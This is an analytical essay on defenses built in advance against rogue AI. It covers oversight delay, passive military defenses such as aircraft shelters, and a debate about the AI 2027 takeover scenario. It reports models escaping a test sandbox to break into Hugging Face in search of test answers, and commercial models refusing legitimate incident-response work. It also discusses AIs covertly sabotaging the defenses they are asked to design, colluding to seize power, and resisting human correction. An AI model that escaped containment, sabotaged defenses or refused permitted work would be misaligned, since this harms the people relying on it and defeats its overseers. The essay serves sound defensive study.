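# Defenses Built in Advance Against Rogue AI: How Far Hardening Can Replace Fast Reaction

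## What problem are advance defenses meant to solve?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Advance defenses are measures that people put in place before such a system attacks, such as software without the flaws an intruder needs, power and water plants that nobody can reach over a network, and stockpiles of vaccines and respirators. Some are passive in the military sense, meaning that they reduce harm without anyone acting against the attacker. Most are older than the worry about AI and were designed to protect against human enemies, accidents or natural disease. They have drawn attention again because a defender AI, the obvious answer to a rogue AI, is at a disadvantage in speed. A defender AI is a system that legitimate actors use, under human authority and law, to protect against attack, so it has to wait for people when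 a rogue AI does not.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records wide disagreement among experts about the likelihood of loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026, it assessed that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the costly cases into accidental ones, such as many interacting systems outpacing their overseers, and adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately works against human control. A rogue AI is an adversarial case, which is harder to manage because the attacker adapts to what the defenders do.

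AI agents have already attacked another company's network against the wishes of the people running them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the intrusion. The models were mostly looking for answers to test problems they could not solve, which is far from a bid for power.

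### The constraint gap

The constraint gap is the disadvantage a defender faces when it must obey the law and submit to oversight but its attacker does neither. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025), a post for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes the legal side of this gap. It argues that a defender AI that does what its operators intend acts on behalf of people, companies or agencies that are legally liable for what it does, so in practice it has to stay within the law. A rogue AI, by contrast, can copy itself onto any server it breaks into, manipulate people, and hire helpers with stolen money.

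The legal limits on a defender AI depend on who runs it. A private security firm can protect its clients' machines but has few legal ways to act beyond them. A police force has wider powers, but only on its own territory and only after somebody has broken a law, so it could do nothing about an AI that gained power by lawful persuasion. An army can act abroad but normally not against its own citizens. Other states may treat its actions abroad as an act of war. A security service can work in secret but runs a similar risk if it is discovered. Otto and SammyDMartin also consider an AI that takes over functions of the state itself. It could do anything the constitution allows, but people would have to trust it more than any of the others, and it might need a democratic mandate of its own.

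Defenders' options also depend on whether the offending system's owner cooperates. An owner who has lost control of a model will presumably let defenders stop it, but one who wants the takeover, or does not believe it is happening, may refuse. In that case, perhaps only a police AI could lawfully intervene.

Legislators could loosen the rules for defender AIs, but Otto and SammyDMartin think this would be hard to pass unless the public understood the danger, and that looser rules could themselves become a threat. They also grant that the defender has advantages: lawful access to money and staff, open communication, credibility with the public, and the cooperation of the authorities. A rogue AI would have to steal or fake most of these. They argue that offense wins if the attacker's freedom outweighs the defender's resources and that edge is decisive, but they leave the overall balance uncertain.

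Defenders work under constraints that attackers do not share, and only some of these are legal. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) lists usability, availability, regulatory compliance and operating cost. Failure is also more serious for defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) explains that an attacker whose AI-written exploit fails can try again, while a defender has to verify an AI-written patch before installing it, which brings people back into the process.

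When Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyze an intrusion into the company's systems, the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) points out that the attacker was not bound by any usage policy. The staff switched to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company now advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. This is a small advance defense, and it closes a gap created by vendors' rules rather than by law.

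Some evidence suggests that the gap between attack and defense can be modest. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports live contests in which AI agents attacked each other's machines while keeping their own in service. When a defense counted as successful only if the service stayed available, there was no statistically significant difference between attack and defense, and attacks with several stages did not reliably finish within the 15 minutes allowed. These results count against the claim that attackers always have the advantage. But the agents could patch their own machines as soon as they found a flaw, so the contests help show how much the need to keep services running hampers defenders, but reveal very little about the effect of waiting for permission to act.

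### Oversight delay

Oversight delay is the time lost while people check evidence and approve a defensive action. The best illustration is a set of exercises at the research organization RAND, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran the same scenario four times in 2025 with groups that included current and former US officials. The players played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. One week later in game time, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which by then had spread through digital systems everywhere.

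During that first turn the players could not settle on a response, because the right one depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to forestall action around Taiwan. Against a rogue AI they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks, which was incompatible with the first response. The players did find some "no-regret options", measures worth taking whoever was to blame, including hardening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications. This is probably the exercise's most direct argument for advance defense, because hardening a system does not require knowing who attacked. The scenario writers chose the one-week gap, so the exercise gives no estimate of how long attribution would really take, but it does show how much officials think depends on it.

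Nobody has settled how much evidence should trigger an emergency response, either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI's experience the following summer fits this finding. One of its teams noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May 2026, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp what the agents had been doing. An alert finally exposed the activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

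Keeping humans involved delays a defender AI's response, but it protects against mistakes and against the AI itself. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that killing processes, wiping a machine or switching off a service can do serious damage, and that an attacker who tricks the defending agent can use those powers against their owner. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, lists people's lack of trust in even well-behaved AIs among the reasons such AIs might fail to protect anyone.

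### The timing condition

A defense that reacts to an attack works only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time the attack needs.

The idea is old in security. Winn Schwartau writes it as P > D + R, meaning that a protective device must hold out for longer than it takes to detect the attack and respond. In his example, a jewelry store's window offers no protection at all. Detection takes one second and the police take two minutes, so the robbers have 121 seconds. Schwartau's R covers both deciding and acting, but for AI it helps to separate them because oversight delay occurs during the decision.

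Suppose an attack takes one hour, detection takes ten minutes, the countermeasure takes five minutes, and approval takes six hours. These numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Detect | Decide | Act | Defender's total | Attack needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval during the attack | 10 min | 6 h | 5 min | 6 h 15 min | 1 h | Over 5 hours too late |
| Barriers slow the attack | 10 min | 6 h | 5 min | 6 h 15 min | 7 h | In time, by 45 min |
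| Approval given beforehand | 10 min | none | 5 min | 15 min | 1 h | In time, by 45 min |
| The flaw is not there | none | none | none | none | cannot succeed this way | Nothing to react to |

Better sensors and faster tools can't save the defender in the top row, because approval alone takes six hours and the attack takes one. An advance defense helps by lengthening the attack or by letting the defender make the decision before it starts, and removing the flaw altogether does both.

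There are also intermediate cases. Since the incident, OpenAI expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With that rule in the example, the total is 45 minutes and the defense arrives in time. OpenAI can adopt the rule easily because it owns the systems it would pause. A government would have to consult more people before shutting down a data center it didn't own. Gruetzemacher suggests that leaders are also more likely to authorize a drastic shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can survive it.

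Lengthening an attack helps only if the defender detects it while enough delay remains to respond. The US military handbook on physical security, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, calls for barriers whose total delay, counted from the first point where a sensor detects the intruder, equals the guards' response time. Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a standard text on the subject, says in an interview by Purvis (2013), *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, that "delay without detection is not effective". Suppose the guards need six hours to respond, and an intruder must get through seven barriers that take an hour each. If the alarm sounds only after the third barrier has fallen, four hours of delay remain, and the guards arrive two hours too late.

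The cause of the delay also matters. If a barrier takes seven hours because getting through it is laborious, an attacker ten times as fast needs 42 minutes. Working faster does not shorten an enforced wait. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the examples of locking an account after several wrong passwords and holding large file transfers until a person approves them. Gruetzemacher goes further, arguing that defenders should base their security on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around.

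Real intrusions often fail the condition because victims detect them too late. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examined a public database of breaches up to 2016. In the 150 hacking and malware cases with an exact discovery time, victims took 198 days on average to discover the breach. Only five cases gave an exact time for the theft of data, ranging from two days to two months. Four of those also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the data was stolen before anyone noticed. Four cases are weak evidence, and the attackers were presumably human. Still, six hours of approval adds little to a 198-day delay. Oversight delay becomes the bottleneck only once detection is fast. AI monitoring may make it fast, and Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days.

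Farhang and Grossklags also describe a case in which detection was immediate. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and told ground control he had done so. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

### The argument for building in advance

The case for advance defense has the following premises. Those marked "open" are empirical and can be tested against the record of software, public health, civil defense and war.

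1. A rogue AI could complete an attack before people had checked the evidence and approved a response.
2. Freeing defender AIs from law and oversight would close that gap only by creating a danger of its own.
3. People can foresee the threat well enough to know what to protect. (Open)
4. They can build the defense before the attack comes. (Open)
5. The defense lasts until then. (Open)
6. The attacker cannot go around it. (Open)
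7. The defense needs no real-time decision, meaning a choice that someone, or some system, must make during the attack for it to work. (Open)
8. Therefore, building defenses in advance can remove much of the defender's handicap.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Attacks on computer networks usually pass through several stages that depend on one another, so one slow stage slows the whole campaign. This is partly why states plant their tools in foreign infrastructure in peacetime. But a patient attacker can complete the slow stages unobserved and leave only the last, fast one for the day of the attack.

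The RAND players had trouble anticipating which infrastructure to protect. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure but did not have one, so they used the government's standard list of critical sectors. An attacker might also go around the defense. Otto and SammyDMartin argue that if winning in a single domain is enough for a takeover, an attacker who wins there has beaten the entire defense, however strong the rest is. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity or a more resilient society would be enough.

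The last open premise may be the easiest to accept too quickly. Gruetzemacher, who favors resilience and wants work on it to begin now, would handle accidental loss of control with circuit breakers that trip without anyone's approval. Under the same framework, the response to a deliberate attack by an AI would escalate in stages, from isolating particular systems to shutting down power grids, and people would have to authorize those steps during the attack.

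## What counts as a passive defense?

The distinction between active and passive defense comes from the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Publication 3-01, 2017), part of the doctrine shared by all the US armed services, defines active air and missile defense as direct action "to destroy, nullify, or reduce the effectiveness" of air and missile threats. Passive defense covers all other measures that limit the consequences of an attack or help people recover from it. It involves no weapons or other active means against specific incoming threats.

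An interceptor missile is an active defense, while a concrete roof over its launch crew is a passive one. Passive defense can still require people to act, as when soldiers run to a bunker at the sound of a siren. The boundary is not always clear. The Joint Chiefs count a short-lived decoy released against a particular missile as active, but a persistent electronic measure that works against many threats as passive.

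Passive defense takes six main forms. Hardening makes a target strong enough to survive an attack, for example by putting aircraft under concrete or shielding electronics against an electromagnetic pulse. Dispersal spreads targets out so that one strike destroys less. Concealment, such as camouflage or radio silence, makes them harder to find, and deception gives the enemy false targets to waste munitions on. Redundancy means keeping a spare, such as a second command post that can take over from the first. Rapid repair, which the Joint Chiefs include under "recovery and reconstitution", fixes what the attack has damaged, such as a cratered runway.

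These measures need very different amounts of warning. A thick roof works even if nobody sees the missile coming. Crews can leave camouflage up permanently or put it up when they expect an attack. Dispersing aircraft at the last moment requires somebody to notice the threat and give the order in time. Repair needs no warning, but it needs surviving crews and a decision about what to fix first. The Joint Chiefs include detection and warning systems in their planning for passive defense because a warning triggers some of the other measures.

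### Aircraft shelters

The Israeli air strike that opened the Six-Day War on June 5, 1967, is the standard example of what happens to aircraft without shelters. Aeronautics Magazine's *Operation Focus* gives Egypt's losses as 186 aircraft in the first wave and 107 in the second. The Israelis claimed to have destroyed about 440 aircraft from all the Arab air forces. The CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces* found that most of these were hit on the ground in low-level strafing attacks, and that Arab protective measures were minimal.

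The Arab air forces apparently had a passive defense in mind. According to *Ignorance Is Risk*, an article reposted on the HarpGamer forum, they had no shelters because they planned to disperse their aircraft to other bases in wartime. The source is weak, but if it is right, the plan failed because it depended on a warning and an order, and the attack came before either.

A surge of shelter building at Arab bases followed. RAND's *Snakes in the Eagle's Nest* estimates that the world's air forces have spent billions of dollars since 1967 on shelters, air defenses and other ways of keeping air bases working. Shugart and Walton (2025), in *The United States Can't Afford to Not Harden its Air Bases*, trace the US shelter program to mortar and rocket attacks in Vietnam, where the Air Force built 373 hardened shelters between 1968 and 1970. By the end of the Cold War, the United States and its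 allies had built roughly 1,000.

China has since built far more than the United States. *Concrete Sky* (2025), a Hudson Institute report by Walton and Shugart, used commercial satellite images to count shelters at airfields within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait. China had more than 650 hardened shelters there and almost 2,000 lighter ones. In the same area, excluding South Korea, the US military had added two hardened shelters and 41 lighter ones since the early 2010s. Across all of China's military airfields, the number of hardened shelters rose from about 370 to over 800.

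Rough arithmetic shows why shelters might be worth the money. *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back years, analysts say* (Seck, 2026) reports Shugart's estimates that a missile able to destroy a hardened shelter costs $20 million and the shelter costs $5 million. Suppose 24 fighters stand so close together on an open ramp that one $20 million missile carrying small bomblets can wreck them all. If each fighter has its own shelter, the attacker needs 24 missiles, which cost $480 million, while the shelters cost $120 million. If the defender builds 48 shelters and the attacker cannot tell which are empty, those 24 missiles would destroy 12 aircraft on average, even if every missile hit and got through the concrete.

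General Kenneth Wilsbach, now chief of staff of the US Air Force, was unconvinced by hardened shelters in 2023. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when American bombs went through the roofs of Iraqi shelters. But the Gulf War Air Power Survey found that at one group of shelters in Kuwait, most of the 2,000-pound guided bombs exploded in the soil between the outer slab and the bunker roof, without fully penetrating the inner shelter. The blast and debris still often left the shelter unusable and would have left any aircraft inside unable to fly. The shelters in Kuwait were empty, so the coalition used precision bombs there without destroying any aircraft.

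Two recent attacks hit large aircraft parked in the open. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine struck Russian long-range bombers with drones launched from trucks it had moved close to their bases, which left air defenses little time to react. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, about twice the US estimate. On March 27, 2026, an Iranian missile destroyed an American E-3 command aircraft, worth up to $500 million, at a base in Saudi Arabia. Walton told Seck that a large shelter would protect such an aircraft from drones and bomblets, though some heavier warheads could probably still get through. The War Zone's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center In New Pentagon Guidance* describes guidance from early 2026 that recommends more netting and cables around critical infrastructure.

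Spreading identical programs over many machines adds much less protection than spreading aircraft over many shelters, because an attacker can fire a missile only once but can use the same software flaw against every machine that runs the program. But removing the flaw protects every machine that gets the corrected program.

### The sliding scale of cybersecurity

Computer security borrowed the military terms but changed their meanings. In Recorded Future's *Threat Intelligence in an Active Cyber Defense (Part 1)* (2015), Robert M. Lee, co-founder of the industrial security company Dragos Security, defines a passive defense as hardware or software that adds security "without consistent input from personnel". His examples are firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic, and antivirus programs. In an active defense, staff help find and counter threats inside their own network. Lee excludes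 "hacking back", or attacking the intruder's machines, from active defense.

Later that year, Lee (2015), in *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security*, placed both kinds in a row of five categories:

1. Architecture: building and maintaining systems with security in mind, including patching them.
2. Passive defense: products added to those systems, such as firewalls.
3. Active defense: people monitoring the network and responding to intruders.
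4. Intelligence: gathering and analyzing information about attackers.
5. Offense: acting against attackers outside one's own network.

In the think tank New America's summary of the model, organizations should spend first on the left-hand end of the scale, because work there makes everything to the right cheaper and more useful. For example, an analyst can spot an intruder more easily on a well-kept network whose normal traffic is known. Most of what people mean by hardening software belongs under architecture, so the purest advance defenses on Lee's scale fall outside the category he calls passive.

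Firewalls and antivirus software also need more attention than the word "passive" suggests. People have to write firewall rules and revise them when the network changes, and antivirus software needs regular updates to recognize new threats. *Addressing Both Sides of the Cybersecurity Equation* notes that defenders configure many of their defenses by hand, often without fully understanding how the products interact. Lee's phrase "consistent input" allows for occasional maintenance, but an attacker who moves faster than the maintenance schedule could make that maintenance urgent.

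Other writers define the terms differently. The *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), a design for software that defends a network by itself, uses "active defense" to mean hindering an attacker by design instead of only reacting after detection, which is close to what others would call passive. By contrast, a former FBI official, in remarks published by the American Center for Democracy, calls continuous monitoring and patching passive, though on Lee's scale monitoring is active and patching is architecture. Because usage varies this much, the labels are a poor guide to whether a defense will work in time.

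### Four tests

The constraint gap depends on how much has to happen between the start of an attack and the defense taking effect. In the Joint Chiefs' account of active air defense, sensors detect an object, and operators or machines turn the detections into a track. They then identify the object as friendly or hostile, and somebody with "engagement authority" decides whether to fire.

The Joint Chiefs set different rules for who can decide to fire, depending on the threat. Authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher, and under centralized control a missile unit must request permission for every target. This reduces the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. For cruise missiles and drones, commanders delegate the authority beforehand to the lowest-level short-range units, presumably because there is less time to ask.

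Each stage in this sequence is a possible delay, which suggests four tests for any defense against a fast AI attacker. During the attack, does the measure work:

1. without anyone detecting the attack?
2. without anyone identifying the attacker?
3. without anyone's authorization?
4. without anyone's action?

"Anyone" includes a defender AI that has to choose a response, but not a mechanism that applies a fixed rule to everyone, such as a lock.

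| Measure | No detection needed? | No attacker identified? | No authorization needed? | No action needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firewall | Yes, for fixed rules | Yes, for fixed rules | Until the rules must change | Until the rules must change |
| Stockpiled drug | No | Yes | No | No |
| Automated counterattack | No | No | Only if given beforehand | No |

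A memory-safe program passes all four. Its programming language prevents it from reading or writing parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch, which removes a common type of flaw. An intruder who tries to exploit such a flaw fails whether or not anyone is watching. But this protects only against that type of flaw, and an intruder with a stolen password can still log in.

A firewall counts as a passive defense as long as its existing rules are good enough. Closing an unused entry point to all traffic requires no knowledge of the attacker, but blocking hostile addresses requires knowing which addresses are hostile. An attacker can also study a fixed rule and look for a way around it, as armies have done with fortified lines. If the attacker finds one, someone has to notice, approve a new rule and install it.

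The stockpiled drug is a passive defense by the military definition, since it limits harm without striking at anyone. It passes only one of the four tests, because it does not matter who released the pathogen. It fails the other three because doctors have to recognize the disease, officials have to release the drug, and health workers have to get it to patients. Many other passive defenses also depend on decisions like these.

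The automated counterattack is the hardest to build in advance. The AICA design allows its agent to annoy attackers, trace them and, in some circumstances, attack them. Even if a counterattack is approved beforehand, the agent must still detect the intrusion and find the right target. Intruders often work through other people's hijacked computers, so a mistake could harm a bystander.

### The case for defenses that react

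Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues for putting more effort into defenses that would fail the first of these tests. The article, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is mainly about people who misuse AI. Nouri thinks neither export controls on chips nor AI companies' safeguards can contain a technology that is easy to copy and available in open models. He proposes "defensive AI" that learns what normal activity looks like, flags departures from it and contains the threat, possibly before any person has noticed.

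Banks already use models that flag suspicious payments within milliseconds. Nouri would extend the approach to power grids, where a model could detect abnormal voltages before equipment is damaged, and to DNA synthesis, where it could halt an order containing toxin genes. The best argument for this is that a system that looks for abnormal behavior might catch an attack nobody foresaw, while hardening protects against the attacks its builders had in mind. William Lynn, then US deputy defense secretary, made a similar argument about networks. Defense Daily reports his "very rough" estimate that routine measures such as patches and firewalls stop 80 percent of attacks, leaving the most sophisticated ones to active defenses.

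In most of Nouri's examples, an error would do little harm. A bank can apologize for blocking a payment, and a laboratory can resume a delayed DNA order, so owners can approve such actions beforehand without much risk. Cutting off a substation because its voltage looks odd is more serious, and a patient attacker might keep its own activity looking normal. Nouri also accepts that defensive AI would need hardening against tampering because it would sit deep inside critical infrastructure, so his proposal depends on advance defense too.

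Military planners combine passive defenses, such as shelters, with active defenses that can stop incoming missiles. The Joint Chiefs want passive measures at every location, including those with active defenses, because a concentrated attack may overwhelm the interceptors. There are also never enough interceptors to cover every site, so some sites depend mostly on passive protection. The radars that guide interceptors also support passive defense by giving people time to take shelter. Shugart and Walton endorse RAND's finding that passive defenses are the most cost-effective way to make air bases resilient, but they still call active defenses essential.

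The 24 fighters show how the effects multiply. Expected losses are roughly

missiles fired × share that get through × aircraft lost per missile that gets through.

Interceptors reduce the second number, and shelters reduce the third. With 24 aircraft hidden among 48 shelters, 24 missiles destroy 12 aircraft on average without interceptors, and six if interceptors stop half the missiles. Without shelters, the same interceptors would barely help. One missile is enough to destroy all 24 aircraft on an open ramp, and an attacker who fired two would have a 75 percent chance of getting at least one through.

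## Could a hardened world hold off a rogue AI?

Aircraft shelters are built against known weapons, but Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants to harden whole societies against an attacker that may be far cleverer than they are. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a sudden and complete AI victory is much less certain than many people who worry about AI assume.

His target is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese rival called DeepCent race to build superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Both end up with misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers never wanted, but the US government keeps trusting OpenBrain's. Control passes to a single system, Consensus-1, which spends about three months covering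 the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

### Buterin's case for hardening

Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but he mostly argues from its assumptions. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit people's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

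Against biological attack, Buterin would combine cleaner air, tests that detect infection within hours, and stronger immune defenses, which he thinks could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He would also sequence genetic material from the environment to find new viruses. This could reveal an attack like Consensus-1's, which works only if nobody notices the infection spreading. Buterin admits that his measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). He doubts that either could produce a quick, clean victory, and he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that is already powerful.

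He is also optimistic about software, because developers with good enough tools could find a program's flaws before releasing it. He concedes that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug finder would do well in the short term. Hardware would need similar checks, with factories designed so that others can verify the critical parts they make.

Persuasion worries Buterin because an AI could convince people that they need no defense. He proposes a less uniform media landscape and AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to its users. A Taiwanese app, Message Checker, already scans for dubious messages on the user's phone. Getting such tools to everyone would take too long in a world that moves as fast as the one *AI 2027* describes, so he would settle for politicians, civil servants and key company staff having them.

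He names three preconditions for all this to protect more than a small community of hobbyists:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them immediately.
3. Consensus-1 does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defense.

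Buterin thinks governments could either lose local control by all coming to depend on one supplier (he mentions Palantir) or keep it by choosing a mix of local and open-source technology. The argument depends heavily on its preconditions. An air filter works no matter who runs the police, but somebody has to allow people to install it and stop drones from attacking the building.

Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves. Hunting every possible attacker would require one dominant power to watch everybody, and a powerful AI could take over that apparatus and use it for offense. He still wants to slow down superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. But he also wants AI to spread widely, because he thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead. He calls both his own arguments and the scenario he is criticizing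 speculative.

### How much a six-month lead matters

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong the next day with annotations. He agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack, including bioweapons. He also agreed that longer timelines would leave more room for defenses and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*.

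But he does not expect such a rival to exist. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, so misaligned AIs develop nearly all the new technology. A trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose anyway. He would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

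Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving the first attack from winning the war. Even if no superintelligence could hack France's power grid, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones produced by the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, points out that Buterin's local control is meant to prevent any one AI from commanding such an army. Finnveden doubts that police forces could compete with a national military, but thinks different AIs might run different military units.

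Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the world, thought a six-month lag "seems fine", since an AI takeover and rolling out broad physical infrastructure would both take years. He also saw Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project.

The effect of the lag depends on how long the attacker needs to prepare. A defender who starts only on reaching the necessary level of AI is ready in time if

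lag + time to deploy the defense < time to prepare the attack.

Suppose the defense takes two years to deploy and the lag is six months. If the attacker needs a robot army that takes four years to build, the defender finishes with 18 months to spare. If the attacker needs only a pathogen that takes three months to make, the defender loses even with no lag. The lag changes the outcome only if the attack takes between two and two and a half years to prepare. So Davidson is probably right that the lag matters less than Kokotajlo suggests, but this helps the defender only if the attack also needs slow construction.

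To hold off a fast attack, defenders have to start before superintelligence exists, using technology that people already have. The case for advance defense is stronger if it relies on this early work than if it relies on a second-strongest AI arriving in time to build the defenses. Even then, the stronger AI may think of a strategy its opponents missed or sabotage their preparations, as Kokotajlo worries.

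### Defenses designed by an untrustworthy AI

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made two objections in the same discussion. One is that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan humans can come up with, so showing that bioweapons might fail proves little. No list of protected targets can fully answer this objection, but some defenses work against a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has imagined. Cleaning the air, for example, hampers any airborne pathogen.

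I find Demski's other objection harder to answer.

In *AI 2027*, AI would produce all the defensive technologies, and the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defense would hinder a takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. A commenter called Viliam gave the example of an AI that designs a deadly virus together with a filter that stops every virus except that one.

Davidson replied that an AI doing this would risk giving itself away. Suppose OpenBrain's staff ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and human experts separately list their own 50. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI left out, the omission is some evidence of sabotage, and the company can train the AI against it. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

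Kokotajlo thought an AI like Consensus-1 could get away with funding many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Some of OpenBrain's staff would suspect the truth but be unable to persuade the rest. He compared the staff to the public today, which doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power. Outside experts could list reforms that OpenAI ought to make, but its failure to make them doesn't convince everyone that the company has bad intentions.

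Finnveden objected to the comparison, arguing that a company's power over its own AI is more like the power the US government and all of civil society would have over OpenAI if they acted together. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and perhaps a few fearful junior employees. The argument stopped there, with the two assuming different levels of suspicion inside the company.

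Davidson's test could catch an AI that leaves out a good idea people already know, but not one that withholds an idea nobody else has had or builds a known defense badly. To catch a badly built defense, people must be able to check the product without relying on its designer. They can test a simple air filter by counting the particles that get through, although Viliam's filter would pass unless someone tested it against the right virus. Software and chips have far more room for hidden flaws. Thane Ruthenis argued that even mathematically verifiable tools would be unsafe if a superintelligence offered them as proof of its good faith, because it could exploit bugs in the proof checker or mislead people about what the tools do. Defenses that people design and test before such an AI exists avoid much of this problem, provided no AI is allowed to modify them later.

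### Whether rival AIs would help

Having many AI companies may not solve the problem. Demski noted that the companies would all train their models with similar methods and data, so the models might fail in similar ways. Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

Davidson asked why the AIs would not make a deal with people instead. A single defector could inform on all the others. People can also use legal institutions to make their promises credible, whereas an AI that is breaking the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to trust it. Ruthenis thought any such deal would be worthless because people could neither verify nor enforce it, and the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them.

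Finnveden supported offering AIs deals but did not expect this to prevent a takeover reliably. Even if people could avoid a takeover by credibly offering AIs a large share of all future resources, he put the chance that they would do so below 50 percent. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals and that people might not. But he pointed out that a much smaller share might be enough if an AI gained little from additional resources. Neither could settle what a superintelligence would want, so neither could settle how much people would have to offer it.

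Kokotajlo asked Buterin and Davidson each to write an alternative branch of *AI 2027* showing how their side wins. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the protective tools, since nobody could build them before 2028 and by then OpenBrain's AI might be undermining whoever tried. Buterin did not reply in the thread. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents a scenario for 2035 based on "d/acc", Buterin's term for speeding up defensive and decentralized technologies. Buterin contributed to the project, but its scenario is a separate future rather than the branch Kokotajlo requested.

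### Whether people would build the defenses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had not read Buterin's essay when he commented, and was answering the more general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI as long as progress is gradual. If so, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even COVID-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, let alone invest massively in fast defenses.

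The history of aircraft shelters partly supports Yudkowsky, since the Arab and American air forces built theirs only after attacks. But those attacks did prompt them to build, and China has more than doubled its hardened shelters without first losing planes on the ground. China was preparing for a familiar kind of attack by a known rival, and it is easier to spend money on that than on defending against a rogue AI. His examples suggest that gradual progress does not automatically produce defenses, but not that societies never build them early.

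Countries that are behind in AI may have a selfish reason to prepare, even if they don't believe an AI takeover will happen. RAND argues that if the winners of the race to advanced AI suffer heavy disruption, a country or company that lost could later pull ahead with even a modest advantage in resilience.

### Byrnes's doubts

In his 2022 post, Byrnes is more pessimistic about defense than Kokotajlo. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. His doubts about cybersecurity and resilience rest on people's lack of trust in well-behaved AGIs, an imbalance between offense and defense, limited resources, and the need to prevent hostile AGIs from arising.

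That leaves Byrnes with extreme measures. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from creating an AGI, or build a massive defense system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. Or people could rely on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, which would avoid oversight delays because no human would oversee them. He considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use AGIs so aggressively and partly because an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

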